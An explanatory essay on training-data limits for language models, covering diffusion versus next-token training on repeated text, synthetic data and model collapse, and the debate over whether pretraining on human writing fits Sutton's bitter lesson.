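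Text diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, may get more out of repeated text than next-token models do. A next-token model has to predict the same tokens from the same context each time it reads a passage. A diffusion model rarely gets the same pattern of hidden tokens twice, because a passage of $L$ tokens has $2^L$ possible patterns.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared diffusion with next-token prediction on 25 to 100 million tokens. With 100 million, the next-token models did best after 50 passes, while the diffusion models did best after 500 and showed no sign of overfitting. The estimated $R^*$ was about 500 for diffusion and 15 for next-token prediction. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage at a larger scale, with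 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes. It also reported that adding noise to next-token training helped but didn't close the gap.

Gao and colleagues disagreed. They trained networks with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes and averaged their scores on six benchmarks:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, usual settings | 46.8 |
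| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token prediction, stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-token prediction, dropout | 51.3 |

Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's activations during training, here 10% of those in the small networks that follow attention. Xu and colleagues' results point the same way. With the usual weight decay, diffusion had a loss of 3.60 and next-token prediction 3.88. With much stronger weight decay for both, the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so this is roughly a tie.)

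Most of diffusion's early lead therefore seems to have come from comparing it with poorly regularised next-token models. But Ni and colleagues' experiment is the largest of the four, and none of the others repeats it with stronger weight decay. When text is plentiful, diffusion needs up to 16 times as much compute as next-token prediction.

Hiding or replacing some of the input tokens can also help next-token models learn more from limited text. Xu and colleagues trained a model on ordinary text and on copies with some of the input tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, which lowered their best loss from 4.015 to 3.841, and a combination of such changes lowered it to 3.805.

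### Text written by models

Developers can also use a model to write more training text, called synthetic data, though Sutton rejects this as a solution. There are three main ways to do it.

The simplest is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing documents in other words or another format, such as by turning a rambling web page into questions and answers. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues found that adding rephrased pages to a noisy web dataset made pretraining about three times faster. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, compared rephrasing with plain repetition. Their model answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. The facts were the same in both cases, so the variety of wording must have made them easier to learn.

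The second way is to have a model write new material, such as textbook chapters and exercises, and filter out the poor results. Microsoft's phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters released in December 2024, was trained on about 40% synthetic data by token count, much of it written by GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored 56% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-4o scored 51%, so a model trained partly on another model's output can outperform that model in at least some subjects.

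The third is to keep only solutions that a program can verify. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, used a language model trained on 100 million machine-generated examples and no human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, worked out what followed from them, and wrote down the proofs. Together with that program, the model solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model was still trained by next-token prediction, on a supply of text with no obvious limit.

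Some of these methods work better than others. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results on many subjects. Synthetic text therefore seems able to greatly extend the supply of human text but not to replace it.

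### Model collapse

The main worry about synthetic data is that errors build up when models learn from other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on a dataset of the same size generated by the previous one. Later models predicted real articles less well and sometimes wrote text that the first model would never have produced.

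Rare things disappear first, even if a model learns the frequencies in its training text perfectly. If a fact appears once in the original text, the next dataset will contain it once on average, but has a 37% chance of omitting it, and then no later model can learn it. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. For a fact that appears ten times in the original, the chance is about 4% after five generations and 18% after ten.

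In the experiment, each new dataset replaced the old one, which is unrealistic. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained a series of small models on simple stories, each time either replacing the old stories with generated ones or adding generated ones to the old. Replacing the stories raised the loss with each generation, but adding to them did not.

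They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a weighted sum to noisy data. If the first model has an error of $\epsilon$, then after $n$ generations the error is

$$\epsilon_{\text{replace}}=n\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon_{\text{add}}\le\epsilon\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<1.65\,\epsilon$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if each new batch of data replaces the old data, but at most 1.55 times as large if each batch is added to the old data. When batches are added, each new one is a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes have less effect.

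However, a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still end up worse than one trained only on real data, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). Gerstgrasser and colleagues also saw errors rise slowly in models that generate images, even when they kept the old data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the original stories they used.

Kang and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence from larger experiments, though they tested only one generation of synthetic data. They saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. This makes sense because a rephrased document keeps the original's rare facts, while a model writing from scratch tends to write about what is common.

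Developers can't avoid synthetic text completely. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. But older text is still available, people choose and edit much of what they publish, and developers filter what they collect. The leading models also kept getting better at prediction while this text spread, which would be surprising if model collapse were already a serious problem for them.

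### Where new information comes from

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that whatever a model writes without further input can't contain more information about the world than its training text did. It may therefore seem impossible for a model to learn anything from its own writing.

The limited supply of human text matters less than it seems, as AlphaZero's progress from the rules of chess alone shows. A network that reads a text once, or even 16 times, learns only part of what the text contains. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter network write new text, then trained a fresh network of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of that size, although the generated text added no new facts. They suggest that the new network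 in effect combined what the first network had learned with what it learned from the original text, much as an ensemble does.

Verification does add something from outside. If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts and a program keeps only the correct ones, the selection supplies

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits of information about which answers are right. That is 1 bit for a problem the model solves half the time, 3.3 bits for one it solves in a tenth of its attempts and 10 bits for one it solves about once in 1,000. The model needs an average of $1/p$ attempts to find a solution, so each further bit doubles the cost. This is a direct way to turn compute into training data, but it works only where a reliable checker exists and the model sometimes succeeds.

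Mathematics and programming have such checkers. A program can't determine on its own what happened in a war or whether a drug is safe, so that information has to come from people or experiments. Developers are already paying for some of it. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports that Snorkel AI, which works with experts to produce training data, reached a valuation of over $3.5 billion in 2026, three times its value a year earlier. But experts can't write at the scale of the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

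Models can also learn from their users, or from the results of their own actions and experiments. Villalobos and colleagues think this will probably become necessary for models to go beyond what people know about the real world. But carrying out those actions and experiments takes time as well as compute.

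## Whether learning from human writing fits the bitter lesson

Sutton wants machines to learn mainly from their actions and the results, not just when text runs short. This makes him an awkward authority for people who cite the bitter lesson in favour of language models.

Pretraining does fairly well on two of the three tests implied by Sutton's essay. It is general, because one objective covers translation, arithmetic, DNA and medical histories, though other methods often match it outside text. It also keeps improving with more compute, but further gains may depend on a supply of text that compute can't easily increase. Most of the dispute is about the third test, that a method shouldn't rely on researchers' knowledge of the domain. The training program contains almost no knowledge of language, but the model learns from text that records what people know.

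### Sutton's answers in 2025 and 2026

When Patel raised the question in September 2025, Sutton said that language models use massive computation and can scale "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further, which would make language models another example of a method based on human knowledge losing to a general one.

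In July 2026 Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, announced Oak Lab, a company that aims to build such systems. In Sequoia Capital's interview about the company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. They are a positive example, he said, because they let developers use enormous amounts of computation, and a negative one because the internet is finite and relying on it eventually holds them back. The limit he describes is still mostly a forecast, since the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than before.

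Sutton also objects that language models have no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so a learner can check its beliefs about what to do. A language model gets no such signal after answering a user. Sutton concludes that pretraining can't supply prior knowledge, because there is no truth for that knowledge to be about. Patel suggests that predicting the next token is a goal, but Sutton replies that it isn't, because the predictions don't influence which tokens arrive.

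This is a fair description of a base model, although pretraining does treat the token a person wrote as the correct answer at each position. It doesn't check whether that person was right. Reinforcement learning adds that check wherever a program can grade the answers, so the objection is much weaker against models trained this way. Patel gave the example of a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, while a machine has to learn the consequences of its actions in the world.

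Sutton's complaint that a model's "weights never change" once people are using it rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. No dataset covers every part, so the agent has to keep learning.

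Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they want if the model keeps learning afterwards. But updating a network on one example at a time damages what it has already learned, a problem Sutton considers "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety a network starts with. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, but the plan doesn't rule out training it on text. So the big world hypothesis is a good argument for continuing to learn after pretraining, but not against starting with next-token prediction.

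### Why Sutton rejects synthetic data

Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it describes a far smaller world than the real one. No such program can reproduce what another person is thinking, or the friction and wear in a robot's motors. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, developers would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

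The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that the loss curve can show which dataset works better, and that several companies have trained self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators when they didn't match reality. He does not object to simulators that an agent builds and corrects for itself.

Sutton and Javed are probably right about robots and other people's minds. Their argument is weaker for mathematics, where a program can check a proof. According to *强化学习之父* (金, 2026), Sutton presented AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as evidence that learning from experience works in a speech at a Shanghai conference in July. AlphaProof learned by attempting proofs that software then checked, which is close to generating synthetic data and keeping what passes the check. Both systems also started from human data,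 AlphaGo from games between people and AlphaProof from a pretrained language model.

### Pretraining as a starting point

Patel's main reply is that pretraining gives reinforcement learning a starting point, since a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one. If only one three-token answer is correct, a network with random weights choosing among 128,000 tokens would find it about once in $2\times10^{15}$ attempts. A pretrained model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can begin learning almost immediately.

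In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary and differ only in degree. For a single token, this is nearly exact. Suppose that a model earns a reward of 1 for choosing the token $x$ that a person actually wrote, and 0 for any other. Its expected reward is $p(x)$, and reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction that raises it fastest:

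$$\nabla p(x)=p(x)\,\nabla\ln p(x)$$

Next-token training follows $\nabla\ln p(x)$, which points the same way as the average reinforcement learning step when the model is rewarded for guessing the true token $x$. But if the model gives the true token a probability of 1/1000, the average reinforcement learning step is 1,000 times smaller, because the model would rarely try that token and discover that it was right. Imitation is therefore a much faster way to learn what someone already knows. The similarity doesn't hold over longer sequences, because a reinforcement learner's choices affect what it sees next, while a model in pretraining always sees what the person wrote.

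Sutton told Patel that in every case of the bitter lesson, researchers could have used human knowledge as a head start and added scalable methods later, but that in practice this always turned out badly because they became attached to the human knowledge. AlphaZero, which trained without human games, played better than AlphaGo, which had learned from them.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replies that Go is too simple and closed to be much of a guide to the real world. Sutton's other example is animals, which learn to move without anyone showing them how to use each muscle. Karpathy accepts this but doubts that they learn from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which would be impossible if it had to begin with random movements. Evolution has already set up much of its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain on internet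 documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution."

The zebra is good evidence that a learner can start with a great deal built in, but not that this start has to come from imitation. Evolution works by trial and error, and it had no human knowledge to copy. Karpathy's argument is a practical one, since nobody has found another feasible way to give a network a comparable start.

Karpathy also agrees with much of Sutton's argument. People wrote the pretraining text, people curate the fine-tuning data, and engineers tune the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. He concludes that language models are not a pure example of the bitter lesson, but are perhaps "practically" one compared with much of what came before.

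Some of the disagreement is about what counts as intelligence. A commenter in the forum thread *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that Sutton is thinking of infants, and Patel of science, mathematics and engineering. This matters because text is a much better starting point for proving a theorem than for learning to walk.

Pachocki considers pretraining central to modern AI and describes other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence it produces. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he says that reasoning models are "rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training". Raschka likewise says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

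Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures differently, as suggesting that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that performance improves with more reinforcement learning compute, as it did with more pretraining. Pachocki and Mowshowitz could both be right, because pretraining can be indispensable without being the source of the latest gains. The growth of reinforcement learning doesn't settle the argument with Sutton. Patel says that defenders of language models also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience, but starting from a language model.

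### Choosing data and writing rules

Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, that Sutton's warning against using researchers' knowledge of a domain leaves a loophole for knowledge that other people wrote down. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose what to learn about and get information of uniform quality. People have to write text, however, so developers have to take what exists, and its quality depends on the writers' incentives. Rogers argues that scaling therefore deepened the dependence on human knowledge while giving researchers less control over it.

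Rogers's most pointed example is how developers choose training data. They often try different selections of text and keep the one that gives the best results on benchmarks chosen in advance. She compares this with older AI programs, for which programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. That covers the common cases but misses many rare ones that nobody has identified.

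Larger models can learn rarer tasks from the same data, so the tail may be less of a barrier than Rogers thinks. But she is right that selection matters. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found, in small experiments, that better data saved more compute than better model recipes.

Rogers also cites FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, because OpenAI reported results on it after getting exclusive access to its data. She argues that even if OpenAI only used the problems to help choose other training data, it would still be putting in human-defined patterns. This is weaker evidence, because she doesn't show that OpenAI used the problems at all, and Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better later without such access.

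Rogers and Sutton have similar doubts about synthetic data. In her conference slides, Rogers says it can teach a model the form of a summary or a question and answer, but the facts have to keep coming from people. Sutton concludes that machines should stop depending on human knowledge, but Rogers thinks this is impossible for language, because human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, and that knowledge keeps changing. She wants developers to credit and reward the people who supply it. She also worries about systems that learn from real-world experience, since a company could train its customer service chatbot on customers who are harmed by its mistakes.

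### Knowledge designed in and knowledge extracted

The dispute depends on the distinction between knowledge that researchers design into a system and knowledge that a general learner extracts from data. A programmer who writes a rule for French plurals is designing knowledge into the system. GPT-2, by contrast, learned some French from the small amount of French text left after its developers filtered out non-English pages.

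Sutton's essay supports both sides. He counts modern speech recognition and computer vision as successes for the lesson, although those systems learned largely from recordings that people had transcribed and photographs that people had labelled. Such transcripts and labels are more deliberate human input than ordinary web text. But Sutton ends by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on physics textbooks contains much of what people have discovered.

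Training on raw web text is consistent with the bitter lesson's advice against relying on human knowledge if that advice covers only the knowledge developers build into a system. People wrote the text for their own reasons, and developers who know no chemistry can train a model that learns some from it. Training on raw text goes against the advice if it covers all human knowledge, including what people have written down.

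A corpus filtered to raise a test score is harder to classify. Suppose developers want better results on a chemistry exam. They train a small model on each of 1,000 mixtures of web text and keep the mixture whose model scores highest. Picking one of 1,000 options conveys at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, so the developers have added far less information than they would by writing chemistry rules. A program could run the whole comparison, which would make it a kind of search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. But people chose the exam, and so decided what the model should be good at. If the developers also pay chemists to pick out useful pages or write new ones, they are supplying knowledge of chemistry, and Rogers' comparison with handwritten rules becomes much stronger.

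| | Raw web text | Mixture chosen by exam score | Pages written by hired experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | People writing for their own reasons | People writing for their own reasons | Experts working for the developer |
| Who decides what the model should learn | Mostly nobody | Whoever chose the exam | The developer and the experts |
| What a new subject requires | Text that already exists | Another exam | More experts |

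Sutton's history suggests that built-in knowledge should help at first and matter less as compute grows, as the tokeniser does. If the benefit of filtering also shrinks as compute grows, filtering is a temporary aid and fits the lesson. If the benefit persists in the largest training runs, human judgement is a lasting part of the method, and language models fit the lesson less well. The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* were too small to show which is true.

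### What each side would have to concede

Defenders of language models can say that "little is built in" only about the training program, not the finished model. The method needs human writing as well as compute, and developers' choices about that writing have a large effect. The models' success so far also doesn't show that text is the best place to start, because in Sutton's account methods based on human knowledge always do well at first.

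Rogers's argument is mostly about dependence on what millions of people wrote, which is different from the kind of dependence discussed in the essay. Relying on human writing is a limitation, but a model that extracts a rule from that writing still does work that programmers once did by hand.

Sutton would have to concede that some of the successful methods in his essay learned from human-made data, and that starting with human knowledge doesn't always keep researchers from moving beyond it. DeepMind went from AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, to AlphaZero, which learned only from self-play, in under two years. In the 2026 interview, Sutton expects people to copy trained robots and let them continue learning instead of starting each one from scratch. So he accepts a head start in principle, and the only remaining question is where the first one comes from.

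Sutton's proposed alternative is also unfinished. In this design, called OaK, an agent sets its own subproblems and learns to solve them. Sutton said in July that nobody can build it yet, and that artificial general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026).
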